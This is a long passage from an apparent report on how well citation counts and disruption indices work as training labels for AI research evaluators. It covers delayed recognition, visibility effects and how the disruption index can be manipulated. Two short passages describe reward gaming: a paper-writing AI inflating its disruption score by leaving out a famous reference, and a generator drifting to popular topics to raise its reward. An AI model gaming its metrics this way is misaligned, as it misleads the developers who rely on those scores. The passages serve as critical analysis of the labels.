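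Delayed recognition is a matter of degree, with no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Many of the extreme cases became influential more than 50 years after publication, often in a different discipline. A 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson went unrecognized for more than a century. No practical citation window would catch these papers. But Ke and colleagues estimate that nearly 90% of papers are already well past their peak. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) summarizes their result as a clear pattern of delay in the top 0.1% of papers. That is ten times the earlier estimate, but it would still be only about 100 papers in a training set of 100,000.

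The delays cause few errors, which would hardly affect an evaluator if they were random, but novel work is especially likely to be recognized late. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, measured novelty by whether a paper's reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, with more credit for more distant combinations. They applied the measure to 1,056,936 research articles from 2001 and tracked their citations over time.

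Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were more likely to be top-cited in the long run but less likely to be top-cited over a short window. These papers also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected, so journal tier would not correct the error in early citation counts. An evaluator trained on either measure could learn that unfamiliar combinations of ideas are a bad sign. It would be able to detect these combinations because the reference list often reflects what the abstract describes, so the errors would not average out.

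The delay may be specific to how scientists receive new work. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) found that novel biomedical papers received their first patent citation sooner than other papers. The study suggests that novel papers face less competition for inventors' attention because they cover less popular topics. If so, early scientific citations undervalue some work that people outside the field have already found useful.

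### What the training studies' labels correct for

Tong and colleagues normalize by pairing papers from the same arXiv subcategory and a similar date, so neither paper gains from belonging to a heavily cited field. But arXiv has only about 40 subcategories for computer science, and one of them, machine learning, covers everything from theorems to medical applications. The labels therefore reward popular topics within a subcategory. The team acknowledges that finer categories might help. The evaluator's gains on closely matched test pairs show that it learned more than topic, but topic still affects the training labels.

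The minimum gap of 8 citations is the same in every field, which favours fields and topics with high counts. A topic whose papers rarely reach 8 citations supplies almost no pairs. For the test on 2025 papers, the team had to lower its minimum gap from 32 to 12 in mathematics and still found only 104 pairs, while physics filled its quota of 300.

Kale and colleagues divide each paper's citations by its age in years and apply the same thresholds to all of computer science. Papers with fewer than 5 citations a year are in the two lowest classes, and the higher thresholds are 15 and 40. A paper from a less cited area, such as formal logic, has to meet the same thresholds as one on image recognition. The evaluator reads the research goal, which usually reveals the area, so some of its rank correlation of 0.756 may come from knowing which areas attract citations.

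This matters less when the evaluator acts as a reward model. All the ideas in a group address the same goal, so any bonus for the goal's area raises every score equally and disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group average. A bonus for something an individual idea can add, such as a fashionable technique, remains. The generator that Tong and colleagues trained could also raise its reward by moving to a popular topic, because its instructions allow it to switch to other domains or entirely new problems.

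Sorting into classes also makes the reward coarser. Kale and colleagues' reward model can give only five rewards, and it scores four ideas at a time. If it puts all four in the same class, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group.

Dividing by age assumes that citations arrive at a steady rate, but for most papers they peak early and then decline. To reach the top class, a paper from early 2010 needed about 640 citations by March 2026, and one from December 2024 needed about 50. The team balanced its sample across years and classes, which should stop the evaluator from favouring certain years, but the same class still reflects sustained influence in an old paper and a strong start in a new one.

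Neither normalization nor hit-paper labeling corrects for slow early citation. Suppose a conventional paper and a novel one appear in the same month and subcategory. After three years, the conventional paper has 20 citations and the novel one has 3. After eight years, they have 31 and 45.

| Label | After three years | After eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred paper in a matched pair | Conventional | Novel |
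| Conventional paper's citations per year | 6.7 (medium) | 3.9 (low) |
| Novel paper's citations per year | 1.0 (low) | 5.6 (medium) |

Both labels reverse. Requiring a wide gap doesn't help, because the early gap is wide but in the wrong direction. Tong and colleagues want to predict lifetime citations, but a label can use only the citations received so far. They list delayed recognition among their limitations.

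The next table summarizes what each set of labels corrects for.

| Source of bias | Tong and colleagues | Kale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between broad fields | Mostly removed | Limited by using only computer science and related work |
| Differences between topics | Partly removed | Left in |
| Age of the paper | Mostly removed | Partly removed |
| Reviews and surveys | No filter described | About 32,000 papers removed |
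| Slow recognition | Left in | Left in |

A better label could combine existing methods. For example, a developer could count only the citations from each paper's first five years, as the fixed-window score in Kanellos and colleagues' software allows, and then compute percentile ranks within subfields. Every paper would have had the same amount of time to collect citations, and logic papers would be compared only with other logic papers. In December 2026, however, the newest papers with a complete five-year record are from 2021, before most of the research on today's language models.

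## How much of a citation count is made by visibility

Normalization compares a paper with others of the same field and age, but some of these papers can be much more visible than others. A paper may get more readers because it comes from a famous laboratory, appears at the top of an announcement email or is praised online by a well-known researcher. The citation count does not separate the citations it gains this way from those it earns on merit.

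Robert Merton described the best-known version of this problem in 1968. He named it the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, because work or people already recognized tend to gain further recognition beyond what merit explains. His example was the French Academy, which has only 40 seats, so someone who just misses a seat may be almost as good as the members but has far lower status. He also pointed out that status brings money, equipment and good students, which lead to better research. In a training label, the error comes from the extra citations a paper gets because its author is famous, not from those it earns by being better research.

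### How equal papers drift apart

In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave a mathematical account of cumulative advantage, in which success makes further success more likely. In a simple version, a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to the citations it already has plus one. The extra one gives uncited papers a chance. If papers A and B have a and b citations, the next one goes to A with probability

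(a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

Here is one possible run for two papers of equal merit.

| Citations so far (A–B) | Chance that A gets the next one | Paper that gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 50% | A |
| 1–0 | 67% | A |
| 2–0 | 75% | B |
| 2–1 | 60% | A |
| 3–1 | 67% | A |
| 4–1 | 71% | |

In this model, every final split is equally likely, so after 20 citations, 20–0 is as common as 10–10. A gap of at least 8 citations, the minimum in Tong and colleagues' training data, would appear in 67% of these pairs, compared with only 12% if a coin toss decided whether each citation went to A or B. A wide gap is therefore weaker evidence of merit when existing citations attract new ones.

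Waiting longer doesn't help either, because the early lead tends to persist. If publicity gives A five citations before B has any, A's expected share of all later citations is six-sevenths.

Luck still decides which of two equally good papers gets more citations, but it averages out over many training pairs if it leaves no trace in the text. The model also exaggerates the effect of visibility, because real papers differ in merit and go out of date, and authors find many of their references by searching for content. Only experiments and close comparisons can show how strong the effect is in practice.

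### When an author wins a major award

*Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) studied scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. The appointment brings prestige and a large research budget. To isolate the effect of prestige, the team looked only at papers the scientists had published before their appointment, which the money could not have improved.

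They matched 3,636 of these papers with papers by scientists who had won early-career prizes but not this appointment. The papers in each pair came from the same journal and year, had a similar number of authors and had gathered citations at nearly the same pace until the appointment. A later gap in citations would therefore suggest that readers were responding to the author's new status.

Over the whole sample, the boost was small and faded within a few years. The team's graphs show no boost for papers published two or more years before the appointment, although the team did find some effect in a regression for papers from five years before. Papers published in the year just before the appointment gained 24 more citations over the next ten years than the matched papers, which averaged 68. This increase of about 35% would move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile.

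The matching is weakest for these recent papers, which had little citation history to match on. The selection committee may also have chosen some winners for their latest work, in which case part of the 35% reflects merit. Azoulay and colleagues found that most of the extra citations did not come from the elite group of scientists who supply the committee's members. This rules out one kind of favouritism, but the committee could still have been good at spotting strong papers early.

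The same study shows how easily a comparison can overstate the effect of status. When the team compared papers written after the appointment and matched the scientists but not the journals, the winners' papers had about 12% more citations. Also matching the journals removed more than a third of that advantage. MIT News' *How the ‘Matthew Effect’ helps some scientific papers gain popularity* gives 12% as the overall boost to earlier papers, but the working paper reports that figure only for later papers, without journal matching.

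The boost was about twice as large in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for papers on newer subjects, for papers that drew on distant fields, and for winners who were younger or less cited. Readers seem to rely on an author's status most when the work is hard to judge. Citation labels are therefore likely to be least reliable for unfamiliar ideas, which also tend to be recognized late.

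Azoulay and colleagues describe a natural experiment that supports the idea that names attract readers. Announcements of proposed internet standards sometimes shortened the author list to "et al.", effectively at random. Hiding a prominent author's name this way reduced a proposal's downloads more than hiding an obscure author's name.

### The same songs in eight worlds

Nobody can rerun science to see how many citations a paper would have received with different early luck. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem by studying music. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

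Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads measured each song's appeal without social influence. Each of the others entered one of eight separate "worlds" and could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so differences between worlds had to come from chance and from people following one another.

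Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without social information, and a song's success varied more from world to world than chance alone would produce. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with a very different group of participants. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), another experiment in the series, found that false information about popularity weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success and reduced the total number of downloads.

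If citations behave similarly, two papers from opposite ends of the citation ranking probably do differ in merit, but the order of two papers nearer the middle is much weaker evidence of which is better. The finding about ordered lists is relevant because academic search engines often place highly cited papers near the top. Social influence may affect citations less than downloads, because a citation has to fit an argument, while downloading a free song takes a few seconds. However, Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real cultural markets than in their experiment, because marketing and media attention add to it. Their experiment shows that social influence can make success depend less on merit, but it doesn't measure how much this happens in science.

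### Head starts given at random

Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues tested cumulative advantage outside the laboratory by giving early success to randomly chosen people on four websites. *Success Breeds Success Up to a Point* (Healy, 2014) lists them as the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the product review site Epinions, Wikipedia, and the petition site Change.org. On Change.org, 66% of those who received a dozen signatures from the experimenters went on to gain at least one more, compared with 52% of those who received none.

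Stony Brook University's *Study Shows Success Breeds Success* reports that a larger gift did not bring more later success. This contradicts the simple model, in which a head start of ten citations is worth more than one of five. The petition result was also fragile, because the original experiment found no significant effect on the overall rate of signing. In *Success Breeds Success in Collective Political Behavior*, Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 nearly identical petitions and a wider range of gifts. This time signing rose steadily with the size of the gift, but the effect was small.

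arXiv announces new papers in a daily list ordered by submission time, which gives some papers extra attention almost at random. Haque and Ginsparg (2009), in *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv*, found that astrophysics papers in first position had a median citation count 83% higher than papers further down. Some authors time their submissions to get the top place, and they may do so for their best work. Among papers that seemed to have landed there by accident, the advantage was 44% in astrophysics, and 38% and 71% in two areas of particle physics.

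*It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) studied the weekly list of economics working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) sends to subscribers. The paper at the top was about 30% more likely to gain views, downloads and citations. Because the order was effectively random, a paper's position carried no information about its merit, and the advantage came almost entirely from visibility.

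Trials of whether promotion on social media increases citations have had conflicting results. In *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?*, Luc and colleagues (2021) randomly chose half of 112 articles on heart and chest surgery to promote on Twitter. A year later, the promoted articles averaged 3.1 citations and the others 0.7. In a larger trial by Branch and colleagues (2024), *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, scientists with many followers tweeted about 110 articles, with 440 others from the same journals and months as controls. Downloads of the tweeted articles rose sharply at first. After three years, these articles had 7% more citations than the controls in one database and 12% more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant.

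The fourfold difference in the surgical trial is far bigger than the other evidence suggests. The larger trial makes an effect of that size implausible in general, but it can't rule out a modest one. If the natural logarithms of citation counts have a standard deviation of 1.1, a trial would need about 1,500 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 12% boost.

We can use the same assumption to roughly estimate how many training labels visibility could change. We pick two papers at random from one field and give one a boost unrelated to its merit.

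| Boost to citations | Source of the figure | How often the boosted paper has more citations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No boost | 50% |
| 12% | Upper estimate in the larger Twitter trial | 53% |
| 35% | Award to the author of a recent paper | 58% |
| 71% | Accidental first place in one arXiv list | 63% |

A single push changes which paper is more cited in only a few pairs in every hundred. But quality is not an overwhelming influence either. In mathematical sciences, for example, the more cited paper has the higher expert score in only about 61% of random pairs. A prominent author may also benefit from many pushes over a career, but the studies above each measure only one.

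### What an abstract gives away

The evaluators that Tong and colleagues trained get no information about a paper's position in an email or who tweeted about it, so this kind of luck is mostly noise to them. They don't get the authors' names either, but some prestige still shows in the text, for example when an abstract describes an experiment that only a rich laboratory could afford.

A paper's wording can also reveal prestige. Established groups often set trends in their field, so their papers use the current vocabulary. Experienced authors also know how to write an abstract that sounds important. If a famous paper was in a language model's training data, the model may be able to identify who wrote it from the text, although this can't happen with papers published after the model's release.

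Even a little leakage can bias a close comparison. Suppose prestige raises citations by 35%, and the wording of two abstracts suggests a 60% chance that the first comes from a prestigious laboratory and a 20% chance that the second does. An evaluator that predicts citations well should then predict about 13% more for the first, even if the ideas are equally good. That difference could decide between two similar ideas, though it would hardly matter between a brilliant idea and a poor one.

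The link between team size and citations shows how hard it is to separate prestige from merit. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Why are co-authored academic articles more cited*, examined 122,331 articles submitted to the REF. Articles with more authors were cited more in all 34 REF subject areas. In the health, life and physical sciences they also had higher expert scores, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.4. The link with expert scores was weak or absent in engineering, most social sciences, and the arts and humanities.

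The extra citations in those subjects must come partly from something other than quality. Each additional author may bring colleagues who read the paper, though teams may also be more common on topics that attract citations. An evaluator that learns to favour signs of a large team would have a reasonable clue to quality in medicine, but would be misled in history. Removing names from the input can't correct this, because the description of the work still indicates the team's size.

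### Matching papers by author and topic

Tong and colleagues tested whether their evaluators had only learned to recognize prestigious authors or popular topics. To test for author prestige, they built 541 pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair were linked to the same computer science professor, so favoring the more famous professor would not help. They also came from the same three-month period and arXiv subcategory. One paper had at least 12 more citations than the other and at least twice as many.

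For the second test, a language model converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The team then built 245 pairs of papers that came from the same subcategory and year and had similar lists. The median similarity was 0.749, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The two papers in a pair differed by a median of 64 citations.

Citation training improved the accuracy of both Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on the two matched-pair tests. If the models had learned only who was famous or which broad topics were popular, these gains should have largely disappeared. On the main test, the same models gained 19.2 and 13.0 points. The smaller gains on matched pairs are consistent with the models relying partly on prestige and topic, but the tests also differ in their citation gaps and mix of fields, so it is unclear how much of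 the difference comes from matching.

The controls don't rule out every effect of prestige. A professor may write one paper with a student and another with a large company, and the abstract may reveal which had more resources. One may also have appeared at a better conference or received more publicity. The pairs matched by topic didn't have to share an author, and two papers with a similarity of 0.75 can still use methods that differ in popularity. The author test covered only computer science faculty in one ranking database, so it provides little evidence about researchers outside established departments.

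Matching also can't remove the effect of visibility from the labels. If a professor promotes one of two papers more, that paper may gain citations for reasons unrelated to its idea, and the test will count a prediction of those citations as correct. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their controls cannot remove every bias in citation-based feedback. A stronger test would use matched pairs with blind expert ratings as the right answers.

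### Changing the author and the venue

Another approach is to give a predictor the names and see how much it uses them. In *LLM4Impact*, Cao, Flicke and colleagues (2026) built a citation predictor from two million papers. One part uses a language model to read a paper's title and abstract. Another represents the network around the paper, including its authors, institutions, venue and references, as it stood on the day of publication.

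The team took 20 computer science papers and changed one piece of information at a time. Changing the venue (the journal or conference) affected the predictions most, and changing the authors affected them much less. This is mildly reassuring about personal fame, but a venue's name reflects both a judgment of quality and the visibility the venue provides. The database also lacked the venue for more than half of the papers and the institution for more than 90%, so the predictor had little chance to learn about institutions.

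Some changes to the abstract also had large effects. In the bigger version of the model, cutting the abstract to its first sentence lowered the predicted five-year count by 48.3 citations, and substituting another paper's abstract lowered it by 35.4. Shuffling the sentences changed it by only 1.3. The predictor evidently responds more to what an abstract contains than to the order of its sentences. These results don't show whether it responds to good ideas or to popular topics, because shuffling preserves both and the other changes disturb both.

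Retraining without the network part raised the average error by 6.6% on papers from the training period and by 4.2% on later ones. Retraining without the language model raised it by 12.6% and 12.9%, so the text contributed more than the network. That could mean authors and venues matter little, or that the abstract already reveals much of what they would add. Training a model to predict the institution or venue from the abstract alone would test this directly. The more accurate its predictions, the more an evaluator could infer about prestige without seeing any names.

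These experiments show which features the predictor uses, but those features do not necessarily cause citations. If good papers tend to appear in good venues, a predictor will use the venue even if publishing a given paper there would not increase its citations.

### When evaluators shape their own training data

So far, citations have mostly come from people choosing what to read and cite. As researchers rely more on AI models to find papers, the models' preferences can also affect which papers are cited. When an evaluator gives a paper a high score, the paper becomes more visible and is cited more, so the score helps cause the citations it predicted. The next evaluator, trained on those citations, learns to give similar papers high scores.

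Language models already favour heavily cited papers when they suggest references. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, removed the references from recent machine learning papers and asked models to supply them from memory. The models' suggestions resembled the human authors' choices in many ways but favoured highly cited papers more strongly. The difference remained after the team controlled for publication year, venue, number of authors and title length.

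A larger study, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba et al., 2025), analysed nearly 275,000 references that GPT-4o suggested for 10,000 papers and found the same preference across scientific fields. The suggestions were about as relevant to each paper's content as the real references. They also included fewer self-citations, so GPT-4o did not make every bias worse.

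Part of the preference may come from memory, because the title of a famous paper appears in a model's training data many more times than the title of an obscure one. Tools that search a database before answering could behave differently, though they may have a similar bias if the search engine ranks results by citations. The two studies measure what models suggest, and authors may reject those suggestions.

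How far such a loop distorts the record depends on how the tool turns scores into recommendations. Imagine two kinds of paper, A and B, and suppose A deserves 45% of the citations but has 52% by luck. An evaluator learns from this record, and a share s of citations then follow its recommendations while the rest follow merit. If r is the share of recommendations that go to A, then A's share of the next round of citations is

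(1 - s) × 0.45 + s × r

The table shows three rounds with s at 0.2 and an evaluator that retrains on the latest round each time.

| Round | A's share if the tool recommends only the leader | A's share if it recommends in proportion to past citations |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 52% | 52% |
| 1 | 56% | 46.4% |
| 2 | 56% | 45.3% |
| 3 | 56% | 45.1% |

With proportional recommendations, the early error gradually disappears. If a tool always recommends the leading paper, the error in this example becomes permanent once more than about 9% of citations follow the tool's advice. The calculation leaves out cumulative advantage among authors who don't follow the tool, which would make the error harder to correct. A ranked list falls between the two cases, because readers mostly look at the top but sometimes scroll down.

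### Measuring the loop and breaking it

The most direct way to measure the loop is to randomize exposure. A literature service could place a few randomly chosen papers near the top of its lists, regardless of their scores, and compare their later citations with those of similar papers it left in place. The difference would estimate how many citations the position creates. The NBER's weekly email provided such a comparison almost by accident.

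Randomly shown papers would also make better training data for the next evaluator, because the current one had no influence on who saw them. A low score would no longer guarantee that a paper stays unseen and uncited. However, some of the papers shown in prominent places will be less useful to readers than the ones they displace.

A service that records how often it shows each paper could also correct the citation counts afterwards. Suppose it shows one paper to 90% of its users and another to 10%, and the papers get 18 and 4 citations from the users who saw them. Dividing each count by the share of users who saw the paper gives 20 and 40, so the second paper now ranks higher. The correction is unreliable for a single pair, because it multiplies the random variation in the count of 4 by ten, but it could work on average over thousands of papers. It also assumes that the users who saw each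 paper were equally likely to need it, which showing papers to users at random would ensure.

Another option is to keep a group of researchers whose recommendations never depend on the evaluator, and train only on their citations. Their choices would still not be fully independent, because they would read papers by researchers who do use the evaluator and find some of their own references in those papers' bibliographies.

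## Whether disruption indices reward what citation counts miss

Even if visibility had no effect on citations, a citation count would show only how often later papers mention a work, not whether researchers use it alongside its predecessors or in place of them. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA and the Human Genome Project's report on the human genome are both very highly cited. Watson and Crick's model replaced a rival one, whereas the genome report built on their structure. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) gives the DNA paper a disruption index of 0.96, in the top 1% of papers, and the genome report -0.017, in the bottom 6%.

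An evaluator trained on citation counts can't learn to distinguish papers that extend existing work from papers that start new directions, because the counts don't record the difference. If papers that extend a popular line of work collect most of the citations, the evaluator will learn to score extensions higher. A developer who wants a model to propose new directions therefore has a reason to try the disruption index. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced it for patents in 2017, and Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied it to scientific papers in 2019.

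### Calculating the index

The index sorts later papers into three groups:

- i is the number that cite the work but none of its references.
- j is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references.
- k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the work itself.

The index is then

(i - j) / (i + j + k)

If researchers cite a paper without its sources, they presumably no longer need the sources. If they cite both, the paper has joined an existing line of work. The k term is meant to lower a paper's score when researchers keep citing its sources without citing the paper itself.

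Suppose 80 later papers cite a work. The table shows how its score depends on which references it lists.

| Reference list | i | j | k | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| One very popular reference added | 60 | 20 | 920 | 0.04 |
| Same addition, if 20 of the 60 papers in i also cite it | 40 | 40 | 920 | 0.00 |
| No references | 80 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The research and the number of citations are the same in every row, so an AI system that writes whole papers could multiply its score by ten just by not citing a famous predecessor.

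A journal would probably reject a paper without references, but the system could include some and still score 1. Leibel and Bornmann (2023) point out in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* that a paper citing only books can score 1, because databases often leave books out. In one sample from a Chinese social science database that does not cover citations to English-language publications, 27.5% of the papers scored 1.

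A single reference can change a paper's score substantially in practice too. Leibel and Bornmann describe a test on Ke and colleagues' study of sleeping beauties, which scored -0.541 within a set of 165 papers on that subject. Removing one highly cited reference from the study's reference list raised the score to -0.176.

The formula also behaves inconsistently when scores are negative. A paper with i at 20, j at 60 and k at 20 scores -0.4. If k rises to 920, the score rises to -0.04, although the continued popularity of the older work should count against the paper. An author who expects a negative score could therefore raise it by citing a famous paper, as long as i and j stay about the same.

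### Attempts to repair the formula

Researchers have proposed many variants, most of which try to limit the influence of popular references.

| Variant | Change to the original |
|---|---|
| No-k index | Drops k, leaving (i - j) / (i + j) |
| DI5 | Counts a later paper in j only if it cites at least five of the work's references |
| 3% variant | Ignores the most-cited 3% of references |
| Dependency index | Averages how many of the work's references each citing paper also cites, so a low value means disruption |
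| Entity-based index | Compares subject keywords instead of counting citations |

In the example above, the no-k index is 0.5 whether k is 20 or 920. But it still rises to 1 if the paper lists no references, because j also depends on the list. DI5 has a similar weakness. If a paper lists only four references, no later paper can cite five of them, so j is always zero.

### Whether experts agree with the scores

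The largest test used F1000Prime, a service where biologists and doctors recommend published papers and tag them with their reasons. *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?* (Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019) compared these tags with the original index and four variants for 120,179 papers. The researchers expected four tags that indicate newness, such as "new finding" and "technical advance", to go with higher disruption scores, and four others, such as "confirmation", to go with lower ones.

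The original index matched five of the eight expectations, DI5 matched six and the dependency index matched four. These totals are weak evidence, because eight coin tosses would match at least five expectations 36% of the time and at least six 14% of the time. The "new finding" tag, which sounds closest to what the index should detect, had the opposite of the expected relationship with all five measures. The "technical advance" tag did better, with papers that scored one standard deviation higher on DI5 having about 21% more of these tags, compared with 7% for the original index.

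Bornmann and colleagues expected papers tagged "refutation" to score low, and on the original index they did. This is probably because papers that cite a refutation usually cite the refuted paper as well, and so count toward j. An evaluator trained on these scores could learn to undervalue studies that overturn an accepted result, even though many people would call such studies disruptive.

"Cancer statistics, 2010", part of an annual series on cancer cases and deaths, had the highest original score in the sample, 0.677. Many authors presumably cite it for its figures and have no reason to cite its sources. Bornmann and colleagues also found a correlation of -0.46 between the original index and citation counts, so training on the index alone would tend to favour papers that fewer researchers use. DI5 had a weak positive correlation with citations.

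Milestone papers chosen by physicists give stronger support. *Physical Review Letters* listed its milestone papers for its 50th anniversary. In *Convergent validity of several indicators measuring disruptiveness*, Bornmann and Tekles (2020) found 39 of them among 44,812 articles from 1980 to 2002, and matched 38 with ordinary articles of similar age, length, authorship and citation level. The milestone papers scored higher than these matches by 0.150 on the original index and 0.239 on DI5, or about 1.2 and 1.8 standard deviations.

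Plain citation counts separated the two groups even better. Milestone papers typically had more than 50 times as many citations as similar papers, a gap of about 3.5 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. The editors may have looked at citation counts when they compiled the list, which would make this comparison unfair to the disruption index. But Bornmann and Tekles matched citation levels only by fifths of the distribution, and most milestone papers were in the top 1%, so a matched article in the top fifth could still have far fewer citations. Some of the apparent disruption may therefore come from a difference in citations, since more citations to a paper reduce the relative weight of k.

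In another test on physics papers, summarized by Leibel and Bornmann, the 3% variant did even better. Milestone papers ranked on average at the 64th percentile on the original index, the 84th on DI5 and the 93rd on the 3% variant. However, the variant's designers chose the 3% threshold because it gave the best results on these milestone papers and a set of Nobel Prize papers, so it may do less well on other papers.

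Lin and colleagues report the closest agreement between disruption scores and expert judgment, using a 2019 survey by Wu's team. Twenty scholars gave 190 responses, naming papers in their fields that had either disrupted or consolidated earlier work. The disruptive papers averaged a score of 0.21 and the consolidating ones -0.011. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.83, so a randomly chosen disruptive paper would score higher than a randomly chosen consolidating one 83% of the time. The scholars had seen examples of both kinds and presumably named the clearest cases. The result therefore resembles an evaluator's accuracy on pairs with a wide citation gap, and is little evidence of how well the scores distinguish ordinary papers.

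Studies of Nobel Prize papers have produced contradictory results. According to Leibel and Bornmann, the 2019 study by Wu and colleagues found an average disruption score of 0.10 for 877 of these papers, which is in the top 2% of all papers. A later study compared 557 Nobel papers with 557 others from the same journals and found almost identical averages, 0.236 and 0.239. In another, 268 Nobel and Lasker Prize papers tended to score lower than papers with similar citation counts. Leibel and Bornmann consider the evidence inconclusive because the results depend heavily on the field, the age of the papers and how long citations have accumulated.

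### Displacing a famous reference

Lin and colleagues offer an explanation of what the index measures. They separate it into two parts:

index = d / (1 + k / (i + j)), where d = (i - j) / (i + j)

The first part, d, compares the number of papers that cite only the work with the number that also cite its sources. It is 0.5 in the example above. The second part, k / (i + j), compares the number of papers that cite only the sources with the number that cite the work. Adding the popular reference raises it from 0.25 to 11.5, which is why the score drops from 0.4 to 0.04.

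In a random sample of 1,000 papers, the most-cited reference received on average 40% of the citations to a paper's references. Lin and colleagues conclude that the disruption index mainly measures whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference. In the median case, that reference has 119 times as many citations as the paper, so most scores are close to zero. About 1% of papers have more citations than their most-cited reference.

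Lin and colleagues give persuasive examples. Watson and Crick displaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's triple-helix model of DNA, and Alan Turing's 1937 paper on computable numbers displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on undecidable propositions. Among 49,077 highly cited papers with scores above 0.2, they also found that about 52% shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.4% for fields chosen at random. They interpret this as new answers replacing old answers to the same question. But authors mostly cite work in their own field, so a better comparison would be with papers that did not displace anything.

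Displacement is a narrower idea than innovation. A paper can displace its predecessor by giving a better answer or by being more convenient to cite, as the cancer statistics probably are. Important work can also score well below zero. Wolfgang Ketterle's team confirmed in the laboratory that atoms can form a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted 70 years earlier. Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize for this work, but the team's paper scores -0.58, in the bottom 3%.

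### The dispute over declining disruption

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology had become less disruptive since the Second World War. They calculated the disruption index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and the average fell in every field. The dispute that followed also tests the index as a source of training labels, because anything that can create a false trend across millions of papers can also create errors in those labels.

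One objection is that longer reference lists push the index towards zero, because a longer list is more likely to include a very popular paper, which raises k. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, report that the average article had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. Among 3 million papers from 1990 to 2009, those with 50 references scored about 0.06 lower than those with 5, after adjustment for year, citations and number of authors.

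Petersen and colleagues also simulated the growth of a scientific literature in which no paper was more innovative than any other. When reference lists grew at the real rate of 1.8% a year, the average disruption index fell much as it does in actual data. When every paper had 25 references, the average rose slightly. Longer reference lists are therefore enough to cause a decline, though they may not explain all of the real one. A follow-up paper, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024), adjusted for these problems in 7.8 million articles and found a very slight increase in disruption from 2005 to 2015.

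Lin and colleagues reply that the length of the reference list doesn't matter once d and the fame of the most-cited reference are held constant. That holds in their formula, but it only partly answers the objection, because adding references can add a famous one. The studies that Leibel and Bornmann reviewed are a bigger problem for Petersen and colleagues. Those studies found that more references go with lower scores in papers with fewer than ten references, but often with slightly higher scores in papers with more than ten.

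Vincent Holst and colleagues raised another objection in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024). They argued that older papers often have no recorded references and so score 1 by mistake. As databases improved, these false scores became rarer and the average fell. The team checked 100 papers recorded as having no references and found that 93 had some. *Nature* published the critique in August 2026. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, says that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected. The published title says more cautiously that such errors "can partially drive" the decline.

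The original team, Park, Leahey and Funk, had already answered an earlier version of the critique in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They applied the critics' statistical model, which accounts for papers without references, to the original data. The index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, a drop nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel Prize paper. They also excluded papers without references from the critics' dataset and still found a drop of about 16 percentile points.

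Park and colleagues found serious problems in the critics' data as well. About 20% of the entries they could check were not research, and the full set included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several children's books. Of the 100 papers the critics looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, the database used for the original study of papers, and it had recorded the references correctly for 45 of those. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, *Nature* published the team's reply on the same day as the critique.

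The reply makes it unlikely that missing references explain the whole decline, but it deals less well with longer reference lists. The model behind the figure of 0.082 keeps the original study's control variables, which Petersen and colleagues had criticized for leaving out the number of references in each paper. Drops in percentile rank can also look large when most scores are close to zero, because a tiny change in score moves a paper past many others. Park and colleagues cite an independent analysis of 114 million papers that allowed for both problems and still found a decline, along with studies that don't use citations. A real decline is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain.

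The problem for training labels is clearer, because a paper's score depends heavily on its recorded references. Going from 5 references to 50 changes the index by about three-quarters as much as the disputed 65-year decline. Even in the original team's cleaner data, 4.3% of papers score exactly 1, meaning that no later paper counted in the calculation cited any of their recorded references. If a developer labelled the top 5% of papers in that data as disruptive, most of the positive examples would be papers that score exactly 1. Comparing papers from the same field and year would remove most of the historical trend, but it would not correct an individual paper's missing or selective references.

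### Novelty and what the text reveals

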